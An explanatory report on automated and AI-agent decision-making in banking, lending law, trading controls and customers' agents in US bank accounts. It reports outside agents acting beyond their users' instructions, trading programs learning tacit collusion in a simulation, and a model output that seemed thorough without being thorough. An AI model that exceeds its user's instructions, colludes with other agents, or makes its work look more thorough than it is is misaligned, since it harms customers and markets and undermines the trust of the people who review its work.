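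A wrongly blocked customer usually gets a text asking whether she made the payment. If she replies yes, the software can lift the block and she can tap her card again. If she has no signal or the bank has an old phone number, she must call, and this may be the first time anyone at the bank looks at her case. EU payments law requires a bank that blocks a card on suspicion of fraud to tell the customer why, beforehand if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards, unless this would compromise security or break another law. The bank must also unblock or replace the card once the reason for the block no longer applies. These duties help her use the card again, but they don't undo the consequences of the failed payment, which may include a missed train.

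### "Agents" that authorise payments in 200 milliseconds

In February 2026, the trade publication PYMNTS attributed such decisions to AI agents, writing in *Banks Shift AI From Chatbots to Autonomous Money Movement* that AI agents in payments "are making authorization decisions in under 200 milliseconds". Read literally, this means language-model agents now decide whether card payments go through, which would be one of the largest transfers of authority to agents in any industry.

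PYMNTS doesn't name a bank, a product or a type of model. The sentence appears in a paragraph about an Nvidia survey and about investment in systems "capable of" routing payments and detecting fraud. The survey covers spending plans, so it isn't evidence of which software authorises payments today.

The speed also suggests that conventional models make these decisions. An agent usually calls its language model several times, to plan, choose a tool and interpret the result. A single call to a large model commonly takes from a few tenths of a second to several seconds, so a whole sequence would rarely finish within 200 milliseconds. A small language model on fast hardware could answer once in that time. But if it received the details of a payment and returned "approve" or "decline", it would be working as a fraud model and would not be choosing its own steps.

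Some new payment models can be hard to distinguish from AI agents because they use the same underlying design as language models. In May 2025 the payments company Stripe announced one such model, trained on tens of billions of transactions. It turns each payment into a set of numbers that other software uses to detect fraud. The model is not an agent, because it has no goal to pursue and no tools to choose from.

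An agent may also work in the background, for example by studying last week's declined payments and changing a rule that a conventional model then applies. It could greatly influence payments without authorising any itself, and the bank would have days to review each change. Without a named system, we cannot rule this out. Still, PYMNTS most likely applied a new name to automated decision models that banks had used for years. The same article reports that most finance leaders still require human checks on material accounting entries and decisions about capital.

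Calling a model an "agent" matters because these models make so many decisions. A bank that renames its fraud model an agent can claim that agents make millions of decisions a day, although customers get the same decisions as before. Upstart, by contrast, generally calls its systems "AI models", which makes its automation rate easier to interpret.

### The law on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's preamble cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Companies may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person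 can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Article 22 may not cover a single declined petrol purchase, because the effect may be too minor, but it could well cover a long block on someone's only bank account.

Lenders often buy credit scores from other companies. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, which was asked by a rejected loan applicant to explain the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that only its clients made decisions. The court reasoned that if only the lender were responsible for the decision, the applicant would have no effective way to get an explanation, because the lender would not know how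 the bureau had calculated the score.

This reasoning would probably apply in Europe to a company with Upstart's role, even if a bank formally made each loan. It also weakens a bank's defence that an employee signed the refusal, if she almost always follows the score. In February 2025 the same court ruled, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that a person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company used her data, and that giving her a complex formula is not enough.

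Britain has since relaxed its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the general restriction in Article 22 and lets companies make significant automated decisions if they tell people about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". An employee who approves a recommendation every nine seconds would probably not meet that test, so a bank can't avoid the safeguards just by having her sign off on each decision.

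American law focuses on making lenders explain their decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders must notify applicants when they refuse credit or offer it on worse terms, treat applicants consistently and keep records of their decisions, according to Upstart's regulatory disclosures as reproduced in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*. Lenders generally must send the notice within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The regulation under the Act requires them to give specific reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to name the credit bureau, so that the applicant can dispute errors. Neither Act gives applicants a general right to have a person reconsider their application.

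The EU's AI Act adds strict rules for AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, which it classes as high-risk. It exempts AI that detects financial fraud, so these rules do not cover a model that blocks a card for suspected fraud. Developers of credit-scoring systems must manage risks, check their data, keep technical documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Banks that use the systems must assign competent staff to oversee them. Legislators have postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Even then, the Act will not require a person to approve each loan, because staff can meet the oversight duty by monitoring the system and intervening when it fails.

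All these laws allow a bank to refuse a loan before any employee has read the application, at least under certain conditions. They mostly protect applicants afterwards, through explanations, corrections and appeals. This protection depends on applicants using it, and many refused applicants will try another lender instead.

### Whether agents merely extend an old practice

Agents arguably continue what banks have done for years. Banks already refuse loans and block cards without an employee reviewing the decision, and customers have legal ways to challenge these decisions. If an agent only supplies data to an existing credit model, the model still determines who gets a loan. A bank could even treat applicants better by using an agent that asks for a missing payslip instead of a form that rejects every incomplete application.

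Automated lending at this scale evidently involves costly errors, even with conventional models that only score and verify applications. One model judges every applicant, so its mistakes can affect a whole quarter's lending. Upstart expects personal loans made in five of the twelve quarters from spring 2023 to early 2026 to fall short of their target returns, although it expects an equal investment across all twelve to meet the overall target. The economy may explain part of the shortfall. Upstart also paid $22.6 million in the second quarter of 2026 to buy back loans or compensate their owners, up from an immaterial amount a year earlier. Identity theft, breaches of lending law and loans that didn't match their description can all trigger such payments, and Upstart's filing doesn't break down the total by cause.

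The argument for treating agents differently from credit models is that agents are harder for a bank to test. A credit model takes a fixed set of inputs, so before changing the cut-off the bank can run a million past applications through it and count how many refusals would become approvals. The bank can't do this as easily with an agent, because the agent's questions affect what the applicant sends next, and past files don't contain answers to questions nobody asked. The agent may also take different steps when it receives the same application twice.

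Errors can accumulate over those steps. If an agent makes 12 choices in a case and gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets all 12 right in about 89% of cases. This assumes mistakes are independent and the agent never corrects one, so the true figure could be higher or lower. A credit model may be wrong just as often, but its error usually affects one approval, refusal or price. An agent with access to email and payments can also send a customer's bank statements to the wrong address or pay out the same loan twice.

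Agents also make refusals harder to explain. When a credit model refuses the nurse, the bank can calculate which inputs lowered her score most and list them in the notice. But if an agent misread her payslip before calling the model, the notice may correctly give the model's reason, "insufficient income", without revealing the error. The agent's explanation of its own reasoning, however fluent, may not match what determined the outcome, so the bank needs a record of each document the agent read and each figure it passed on.

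The long history of automated lending is therefore good evidence that banks, customers and legislators accept decisions made without human review. It is much weaker evidence that agents will make those decisions safely, because that history comes from systems with a narrow set of possible outputs. An agent differs least from those systems when it only fetches documents for an established model, and most when it can weigh conflicting evidence, make an exception to the lending policy and send the money itself.

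## AI agents inside large banks and trading firms

Large banks often describe their AI agents as colleagues. BNY has "digital employees", Goldman Sachs talks of a "digital co-worker", and JPMorgan wants every employee to have a personal AI assistant. The banks have been more specific about what these agents do than about who must approve the results. Most of the detailed statements date from 2025 and early 2026, so the banks may since have given the agents powers they haven't announced.

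### BNY's digital employees

BNY, formerly Bank of New York Mellon, holds securities and processes payments for other financial institutions. In June 2025 it told the Wall Street Journal that it had dozens of digital employees, each with its own login and a human manager. By October it reported more than 100, alongside about 50,000 human staff.

The Journal described two types of AI agent at BNY. One finds security weaknesses in the bank's code and writes fixes, and the other checks payment instructions. BNY runs many copies of each type and confines each copy to one team, which limits how much of the bank's information each one can reach.

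An agent with a login can open the same applications as an employee, but its permissions determine what it can do in them. If a payment instruction names one company but gives another company's account number, an agent that can only read the payment system could flag the mismatch. An agent that can also write to the system could correct the account number and release the money. When BNY introduced its digital employees, it did not publish their permissions.

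An AI agent's human manager may not review each of its decisions. The manager might approve each corrected payment before it is sent, or might look at a weekly error rate, as a supervisor does with experienced staff. BNY's public statements in 2025 did not make clear which arrangement applied to payments.

The published results are also hard to interpret. The number of digital employees is a weak measure of how much authority a bank has given its software, because the bank can double that number by running a second copy of the same software for another team. OpenAI, which supplies models to BNY, says in a customer story that an AI assistant cut the bank's review of a supplier contract from four hours to one. The story describes lawyers working faster, so it isn't evidence that the software approves contracts.

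### Goldman Sachs's agents for accounting and onboarding

In February 2026, Goldman Sachs's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, told CNBC that engineers from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had spent six months inside the bank building agents with its staff. The agents were designed to account for trades and to vet and onboard clients. Argenti expected to launch them soon but gave no date or results, so the interview is not evidence that the agents had made any decisions.

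Much of the accounting work is finding out why two sets of records disagree. For example, Goldman's books might show a sale of 10,000 shares at $41.20 while the buyer's show $41.02, a difference of $1,800 in total. An agent could open the trade confirmation, find that someone had swapped two digits, and draft a correcting entry. Argenti did not say in the interview whether the agent could post such an entry alone or an accountant would have to post it.

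Chris Churchman, another Goldman executive, wants people to keep control of decisions that involve high risk and great uncertainty. He runs Marquee, the bank's digital platform for institutional clients, which offers market data, risk analysis and trading. Marquee's AI functions were still available only inside Goldman, according to Realtid's *Goldman Sachs-chef varnar för dummare bankanställda*, a Swedish report based on CNBC's coverage.

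He thinks the hardest technical problem is making the answers fully accurate and auditable, according to HotNews.ro's *Un important bancher explică paradoxul cu care se confruntă Wall Street*. When he pressed the software during development, it replied that it was better at seeming thorough than at being thorough. A language model's description of itself is poor evidence of how it works, but output that seems thorough is a real difficulty for reviewers, because a careless file that looks careful is easy to approve.

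Churchman also doubts that banks will keep producing people who can review this work. Junior traders learn by answering clients' requests for prices while experienced traders watch. He said Goldman could "absolutely" automate this, but asked whether it would still have senior traders who fully understood what they were doing. Without them, the bank could keep a person at every approval step and still lose much of the protection that human review provides.

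### A new client's file, from documents to sign-off

Client onboarding shows how much an agent can decide before a person signs off. Suppose an investment fund wants to trade bonds with a bank. The bank must find out who owns the fund, check its owners against sanctions lists and judge the risk of money laundering. The steps below are simplified and don't describe Goldman's system.

The fund uploads its registration papers, an ownership chart and copies of passports. The agent extracts the names and dates, compares them with a public company register and emails the fund to ask for a missing page. It then works out who owns the fund. American rules generally require banks to identify anyone who owns at least 25% of a client company, including through other companies. Here a woman owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 50% of the fund, so her share is 0.60 × 0.50 = 30% and the bank must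 identify her. Her cousin owns the other 40%, which gives him 20% of the fund, below the threshold.

If the agent misreads the holding company's stake as 40%, the woman's calculated share becomes 24%. She drops off the list of owners, and the later checks never cover her.

Next, conventional screening software compares the remaining names with sanctions lists and returns 12 possible matches, mostly people with similar names. The agent compares dates of birth and nationalities, dismisses 11 matches and marks one as uncertain. It writes a summary with a proposed risk rating and sends the file to an analyst. The analyst investigates the uncertain match and passes the file to a compliance officer, who accepts or rejects the client. If the officer accepts the client, other software opens the account.

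The compliance officer makes the decision by signing, so the bank hasn't accepted the client without human review. But if the analyst and the officer read only the summary and the uncertain match, nobody has checked the ownership calculation or the 11 matches the agent dismissed. At that rate, with 2,000 new clients a year, the agent would dismiss 22,000 matches. If one dismissal in 5,000 were wrong, about four signed files a year would include someone on a sanctions list whom this check had missed.

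Requiring the analyst to reopen every match would catch more of these errors but lose much of the time saved. The bank could instead require a second check in certain cases, such as when an owner's share is calculated at between 20% and 25%. That rule would have caught the misread stake above.

The agent may also reject some clients without human review if the bank lets it close applications that stay incomplete for 30 days. The compliance officer never sees these applications. When a bank says onboarding has human approval, it may be referring only to the clients it accepts.

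### JPMorgan's agents

JPMorgan's best-documented AI system, LLM Suite, is an internal portal that gives more than 200,000 employees access to language models from outside developers. In September 2025 the bank's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, told CNBC that JPMorgan was in the early stages of using agents for tasks with several steps. In a demonstration, the system drafted a presentation for a client meeting in about 30 seconds. A banker can correct such a draft and still decides what the client sees.

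JPMorgan's asset management arm has come closer to delegating a decision. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the division would stop using outside advisers on how to vote at American companies' shareholder meetings. Instead, an internal AI system called Proxy IQ would analyse data from more than 3,000 meetings and make recommendations to portfolio managers. This is decision support, because the managers decide how to vote, but it is harder to tell how much they consider each vote. If each meeting had ten items on its ballot, the managers would receive more than 30,000 recommendations, and they might well accept most of the routine ones without reading them.

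JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October 2025 that the bank spent about $2 billion a year on AI and gained about the same amount in benefits. These figures cover all of the bank's AI, including older fraud-detection models, so they can't show how much agents contribute.

Raman Jones (2026) reports in *AI won't stay in its risk category* that JPMorgan's annual filing listed AI as a separate risk factor for the first time. But a bank can warn investors about what could go wrong without disclosing which systems its AI agents can change.

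### Job titles and documented authority

| Bank and its wording | Documented task | Role of people | Published result | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNY, "digital employees" | Repairing code and checking payment instructions | Each agent has a human manager | More than 100 agents by October 2025 | Whether any agent can change or release a payment alone |
| Goldman Sachs, "digital co-worker" | Accounting for trades and vetting clients, both in development in February 2026 | Not specified for these agents | None at the announcement | Which agents went live, and whether they can post entries |
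| JPMorgan, personal assistants and agents | Drafting documents and recommending shareholder votes | Bankers edit drafts and portfolio managers decide votes | About two billion dollars a year in benefits from all its AI | Which agents can change clients' records |

The banks' public statements don't show whether an agent at any of the three accepts a client or sends a client's money before a person has seen the case. A bank can call an agent "autonomous" because it works through client files all night without further instructions, even if an analyst reviews every file in the morning. A title such as "digital employee" is no clearer, since human employees range from trainees who can't send a letter unchecked to managers who can approve a million-dollar loan.

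Banks have good reasons to keep their AI agents' permissions secret. A public list of the agents that can release payments would help criminals choose which ones to deceive. Publishing permissions would also show competitors which tasks the bank has automated. But secrecy also lets a bank tell investors that its agents act autonomously while assuring customers that people remain in charge.

Supervisors can ask firms for details about their AI agents, and British supervisors will soon receive more. Legal 500 reports that the Financial Conduct Authority will extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. Such incident reports could show where an agent's action took effect before anyone noticed a mistake, although the public may see only summaries.

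### Algorithms that place orders within limits

Firms have long let trading software act without human review. An execution algorithm, for example, carries out an order that a person has already decided on. A pension fund might decide to sell 600,000 shares. Selling them all at once would push the price down, so its trader sets the algorithm to account for no more than 10% of market volume and never to sell below $19.50. If 50,000 shares change hands in five minutes, the algorithm sells up to 5,000 of them. At that pace, it sells 390,000 shares in a trading day of six and a half hours and finishes the next day.

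The trader decides what to sell, how much and on what terms. The algorithm may then place thousands of small orders, choosing the time, price and exchange for each, without anyone reviewing each one. This resembles constrained execution in the British survey, except that the software is usually an automated model or a set of rules rather than an agent.

Banks were using machine learning to execute trades well before language models became common. In 2017 the Financial Times reported on LOXM, a JPMorgan program that had learned from past and simulated trades how to carry out clients' share orders quickly and at good prices. Such a program makes many choices about how to trade, but the client still chooses the shares.

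### Pre-trade checks, kill switches and Knight Capital

Because nobody can read each order, firms rely on automatic pre-trade checks. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to block orders that are priced too far from the market or are too large in value or volume, and to limit how many messages an algorithm sends to an exchange. The rules also require a kill switch, which immediately cancels a firm's unexecuted orders. A 2010 US rule requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits or that appear to be mistakes.

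In 2012, these controls failed to work together at Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares. According to a 2013 enforcement order from the SEC, the American securities regulator, Knight's technicians had installed new trading code on seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained a function that the firm had stopped using years earlier, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched that function on.

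When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server began sending orders to fill 212 customer orders and kept sending them after those had been filled. In about 45 minutes it made more than four million trades. Knight lost over 460 million dollars, and outside investors had to rescue it within days.

Knight had warnings and limits, but neither was connected to anything that could stop the orders. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit that no automatic control enforced. While looking for the cause, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which let the old function run on those servers too.

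Knight needed a check on its total position and a practised way to shut the system down. A check on the size of each order would have done little, since the orders were small. Even a kill switch would have left the firm with the positions it had already built up. By the end, it had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own.

Knight's software was not AI and did not set its own goals, but its failure is relevant to AI agents because staff were watching the market that morning and still could not intervene in time. A person supervising a system "on the loop" needs a clear alarm and the authority to stop it, and the system must act slowly enough for the person to limit the damage.

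### Who decides what to trade

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网, which relays a Financial Times report of 13 November 2026. Taken literally, this would be hard to reconcile with the execution algorithms, which decide the timing and price of each small order. The firms more plausibly mean that people choose what to buy or sell and software carries out the trade, or that they don't give such decisions to the newer language-model agents.

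In July 2024 the hedge fund firm Bridgewater launched a fund of about $2 billion that, according to Bloomberg, relied mainly on machine learning to make investment decisions. Bridgewater's staff may be able to overrule every trade, or the firm may not class the fund's models as AI that decides by itself. Because the firm has good reason to keep a profitable strategy secret, outsiders can't tell how often its staff change what the models propose.

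Other funds have openly let software choose their trades. Aidyia, a Hong Kong hedge fund, told Wired in 2016 that its AI made all of its share trades without human intervention. Numerai, based in San Francisco, combines predictions from models that thousands of outside data scientists submit, and the combined model directs its hedge fund's trading. In August 2025 Numerai said JPMorgan's asset management arm, which invests clients' money, had secured the right to invest up to 500 million dollars in its strategies.

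These funds mostly use automated decision models that predict prices and use the predictions to build a portfolio. Like automated lending, they provide little evidence about language-model agents.

Investment firms have so far used agents mainly for research. In 2025 the British fund manager Man Group told Bloomberg about AlphaGPT, a system that generates trading signals, writes the code for them and tests them on past data. Staff must approve a signal before the firm trades real money on it. Once they do, conventional software can act on the signal every day without anyone reviewing each trade. The value of the approval depends on whether staff can recognise a signal that fitted the past data by chance.

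Such chance results are common when agents can test many signals. If an agent tests 1,000 worthless signals and each has a 1% chance of passing by luck, about ten will pass. A team that used to test 50 such signals a year would have seen one pass about every two years.

Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reports that all three firms are extending their use of AI in investment research and operations. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks, but that this could change quickly, according to CNA. Her account is consistent with the British survey, in which the share for agents that execute trades or take similar actions was at most 9%, even including plans for the next year.

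### Jonathan Hall on delegation to agents

On 11 November 2026, Jonathan Hall gave a speech on what AI agents mean for financial stability. Hall was an outgoing external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system. According to Legal 500's summary, he used three case studies to argue that agents may bring a "new age of delegation" but that delegation itself is an old problem.

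The principal-agent problem arises when a principal, such as a bank, gives a task to an agent, such as a trader, whose aims don't quite match the bank's. A trader who receives a bonus for profits but doesn't pay for losses will tend to take too much risk. An AI agent receives no bonus, but its instructions can produce a similar mismatch. If a bank tells it to keep trading costs low, it may delay selling a falling bond because selling would raise those costs.

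If the problem is old, banks already have some of the remedies, including position limits, separate risk departments and managers who answer for their staff. Hall accordingly stressed governance, transparency and accountability, and said AI agents must comply with existing rules, but did not call for new regulation. His position has been fairly consistent. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, he warned in May 2024 about "deep trading agents", semi-autonomous AI systems that traders may not fully understand. He said then that heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong. In October 2025 he told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time, Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

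The comparison with human traders is weakest where many firms use similar agents. Agents built on the same model may react alike to the same news, without the variety that traders' different experience can bring. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Hall himself warned of collusion between trading agents, greater volatility and a threat to liquidity, the ease with which investors can find someone to trade with. The committee also examined how agents at different institutions might respond to the same information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

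Trading agents can collude without communicating. 凤凰网 describes a simulation from the Wharton School in which trading programs gradually moved towards manipulated prices just by responding to one another. According to Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, this can happen because each program learns by trial and error that trading aggressively moves the price and leads the others to trade aggressively too, which lowers everyone's profit. The programs learn to hold back, and together they earn more than they would in a competitive market. These were simple learning programs in an artificial market, so the work shows that such collusion is possible, but not that it occurs on real exchanges. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned of collusion, herding and market manipulation five days after Hall's speech, as reported in CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*.

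Controls inside each firm can't fully deal with these effects. Suppose 20 firms each allow an agent to sell up to 50 million dollars of a bond in an hour, and all 20 agents sell the maximum in response to the same headline. Every order passes its own firm's checks, but together the agents sell a billion dollars of a bond that might normally trade 200 million in a day. No manager at any of the firms could see the total in time. This is the best argument for the measures Breeden said the Bank was considering, including circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the whole market.

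## Customers' AI agents in US bank accounts

In the autumn of 2026, American banks also had to deal with their customers' personal AI agents. In September, Meta launched Muse, an agent that can browse the web, fill in forms and make purchases, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. OpenAI released its own agent, Dots, a few weeks later.

Customers' AI agents could remove the last human check on ordinary payments. When a customer pays a bill on her bank's website, no employee reads the transfer, but she chooses the amount and submits the payment herself. If her agent logs in and pays, the money may leave her account before anyone has seen the payment.

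### How an outside agent gets into an account

Suppose a customer asks her agent how much she spends on restaurants. The simplest way to let it find out is to give it her banking username and password. The agent logs in to the bank's website and reads her transactions from the screen, a method known as screen scraping that some financial apps have long used. Jeremy Barnum, JPMorgan's chief financial officer, called the sharing of passwords "not secure", according to NDTV Profit's *JPMorgan's AI Restrictions Explained*. Once logged in, the agent can do almost anything she can do on the website, including send money, even though she asked only about restaurants.

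A customer can instead connect an agent through a company such as Plaid, which links apps to bank accounts. Typically, she logs in on the bank's own page and chooses which accounts to share. The bank then issues a digital key that works without her password. The bank can let the key show her balances without allowing payments, and can cancel it at any time. With this read-only access, the agent can recommend moving money, but the customer has to move it herself, so the agent provides only decision support.

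An agent that uses a shared password is harder to control because the bank receives the correct login details. The bank may still see clues, such as a connection that doesn't come from the customer's device. But Digital Transactions (2026) quotes Faulkner, an industry commentator, as saying that banks "cannot reliably distinguish" a customer from an agent acting for her. Fraud models are trained on years of human behaviour, so they may block an agent that is doing what its user asked and approve one that isn't.

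Even a bank that detects every AI agent can't see what the customer told the agent to do. If an agent moves $5,000 to a savings account elsewhere, the bank sees the transfer but not the conversation before it. The customer may have asked for the transfer, or only for advice on interest rates.

### From Dimon's warning to the Axios report

An analyst asked about agents on JPMorgan's quarterly earnings call on 13 October. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, answered that the bank would not let "just any outside agent" into customer accounts. "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them," he said, as quoted in ABC Money's *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts* (2026). He added that the bank was "not against agents or for agents" and used them internally. He described a risk but mentioned no actual incident.

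The next day Brian Moynihan, chief executive of Bank of America, told CNBC that a human should authorise any money leaving an account. That human would be the customer, so the bank could meet this condition without an employee reviewing the payment. But it would have to ask her through a channel that her agent can't use. If the bank texts her a code and the agent can read her messages, the agent may be able to approve its own payment.

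*Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 22 October, reported that large banks were detecting outside AI agents in customers' accounts. Some agents had attempted actions that their users did not appear to have asked for, and some had contacted call centres. These claims came from unnamed sources, who said that customers had generally given the agents permission and their login details, which breaks most banks' rules.

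The same day, Reuters cited two unnamed sources of its own who said that major banks were blocking outside agents. A person in the industry told Reuters that banks typically flag and block transactions by agents with shared passwords, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. Banks may recognise many agents as software without knowing what their users asked for, which would reconcile this with Mills's report that many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity.

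Reuters' sources confirmed only the blocking. The claim that agents exceeded their instructions came from Axios alone, as IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out. The many articles that repeated the claim add no evidence.

David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, replied on X that most of the activity in the Axios report involved customers who had shared their passwords so that agents could act for them. He wrote that such cases might break the banks' terms but were "in no way cyberattacks". He wanted banks to support agents that customers had authorised, though he accepted read-only access as a possible limit and urged caution about letting agents make transactions. According to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills largely agreed about the facts. She said the agents were mostly following their users' instructions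 without the bank's permission, and weren't hacking or draining accounts.

### What the evidence supports

Much of the confusion comes from the word "unauthorized", which can describe three situations. A customer may have let an agent log in without the bank's permission. She may have let it log in but not approved a particular transfer. Or a criminal's agent may have stolen her password and have no one's permission. Most of the cases Axios described are of the first kind, but a reader who sees "unauthorized AI agents" in a headline is likely to think of the third.

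Several firms restrict outside agents, and agents do try to get in, according to named executives and official statements. The only published count comes from Rick Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, who said the firm was blocking attempts by the major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week. He called this "not many", which seems fair for a firm with tens of millions of accounts. Schwab can count only the agents it detects, but even if it caught only one in ten, 20 blocks would mean 200 attempts a week, which would still be few.

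The claim that agents exceeded their instructions rests on unnamed sources. Mills gave CBS News one example, in which an agent called a bank with a complaint without first consulting the account holder. This may well have happened, but it is hard to tell whether the agent exceeded its instructions without seeing them. A customer who told her agent to get a fee refunded might be surprised that it phoned the bank, even if the call fell within her instructions. Axios published neither the instructions nor the number of cases.

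No published evidence shows that agents moved money on a large scale against customers' wishes. Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money through the activity that Axios and Reuters described. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* concludes that the reports don't establish widespread unauthorised transfers.

Some outlets went beyond these facts. The headline of NDTV's *Top US Banks Block AI Agents As Bots Access Customer Accounts* ends "Without Consent", but the article describes no access without consent and says that some customers had shared their passwords. Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report claims unvetted AI agents* turned Axios's statement that some agents "appear" to act independently into a finding that agents were taking actions without customers' permission. Axios's own headline accurately called the agents "unvetted",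 but its article also called them unauthorized and described a "nightmare" for banks.

### What each firm allows

By late October the firms had taken similar but not identical positions. The table covers outside agents only.

| Firm | Logging in and moving money | Read-only access | What the firm says it has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | Has begun to block outside agents, according to unnamed sources | No stated position | No "rogue AI agents" on its platforms |
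| JPMorgan | Bars logins with customers' passwords; agents can't send money or pay bills | Yes, through Plaid and similar companies | No figures |
| Bank of America | Limits access and wants a human to authorise money leaving an account | Yes, through authorised connections | No figures |
| Wells Fargo | No specific block reported | No stated position | No public comment |
| Citi | Bars both | Limited, through approved providers | No figures |
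| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents, including Muse | Yes, and it is developing a new connection for AI tools | Blocks in the "tens and twenties" each week |

There is the least evidence about Wells Fargo. Axios names it among the banks racing to contain the risk, but Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* lists no measure that Wells Fargo itself has taken. Collins (2026) reported on 28 October, in *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*, that Bank of America had since told customers to stop sharing their passwords with agents.

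Schwab's planned connection would let agents retrieve balances and do research but not start transactions. It uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to other software. Schwab's permissions would have to block transactions, because the standard doesn't make a connection read-only.

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents away from payments. The average American checking account pays 0.1% interest, or 10 dollars a year on a balance of 10,000 dollars. An agent that moved the money to an account paying 4% would raise that to 400 dollars. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold 1.6 trillion dollars in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the banks about 47 billion dollars a year, nearly half of their combined earnings, according to a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, summarised in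 The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*.

JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves her money to earn more interest, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). The bank also gains from permissioned connections, because Plaid agreed to pay for access to data after a dispute in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*. Shared passwords are still risky, whoever profits from banning them, and Morgan Stanley's block is a reasonable precaution even if it has never encountered a rogue agent. But a bank worried only about security could give customers a safe way to let their agents make small payments, and JPMorgan has set no date for allowing agents to act in accounts.

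### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Banks want to settle who is liable for what customers' agents do, and several reports suggest that new contract terms will make customers liable. The reports do not show that banks have already made customers pay. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* reports that Wells Fargo and JPMorgan are updating their agreements to clarify liability and restrict automated access, but it does not quote any of the new terms. JPMorgan has warned that customers who authorise outside agents may take on liability. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that Bank of America is writing rules on the subject with agent developers.

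US law may already put much of the loss from an AI agent's unwanted transfers on the customer. Under the federal rules on electronic payments, a consumer who promptly reports a stolen card or password generally loses at most 50 dollars to unauthorised transfers. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if she gave her password to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. The official commentary applies this even when that person, such as a relative, takes more than she allowed.

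By analogy, if she asks her agent to pay an $84 electricity bill and it pays $840, the bank may owe her nothing, and she would have to recover the money from the electricity company or the agent's developer. It is less clear how the rule applies to software, since an agent is not a person, although the company that runs it may count as one. Officials believe this part of the law may need clarifying, according to The Paypers. New contract terms could warn customers about the risk but can't take away their rights under the statute.

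The brokerage Robinhood instead lets customers open separate accounts for agents, with spending limits and a kill switch, but the customer bears the risk, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. A customer who puts $500 in such an account can lose at most $500, provided the agent can't borrow or reach her other money. Theo Wasserberg of the finance-software company Embat proposes something similar for banks, modelled on the mandates that let employees use a company's account within set limits. Under either scheme, an agent could make payments without human review, but only up to a limit the customer had already set.

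### Britain's regulators on personal agents

Four British regulators were preparing for the same products before Muse reached the country. The FCA, the competition authority (CMA), the data-protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator (Ofcom) work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Their joint statement of 30 October explains how existing law applies to personal agents and what related work each regulator is doing, according to the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026).

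The regulators welcome personal agents but warn that they may "amplify and accelerate risks and introduce new ones". Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) lists fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations among these risks. Businesses should consider how consumers give an agent permission and how they will know when it is acting for them. They should also work out who is responsible if something goes wrong, and disclose any commercial interest behind an agent's recommendations.

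The FCA has left firms to decide whether to accept payments instructed by AI agents. In November guidance, it asked them to consider whether doing so is appropriate and what liabilities it could create, according to The Paypers. It also said firms should work out how to recognise an agent and establish what its user has allowed it to do, which American banks were struggling with in October.

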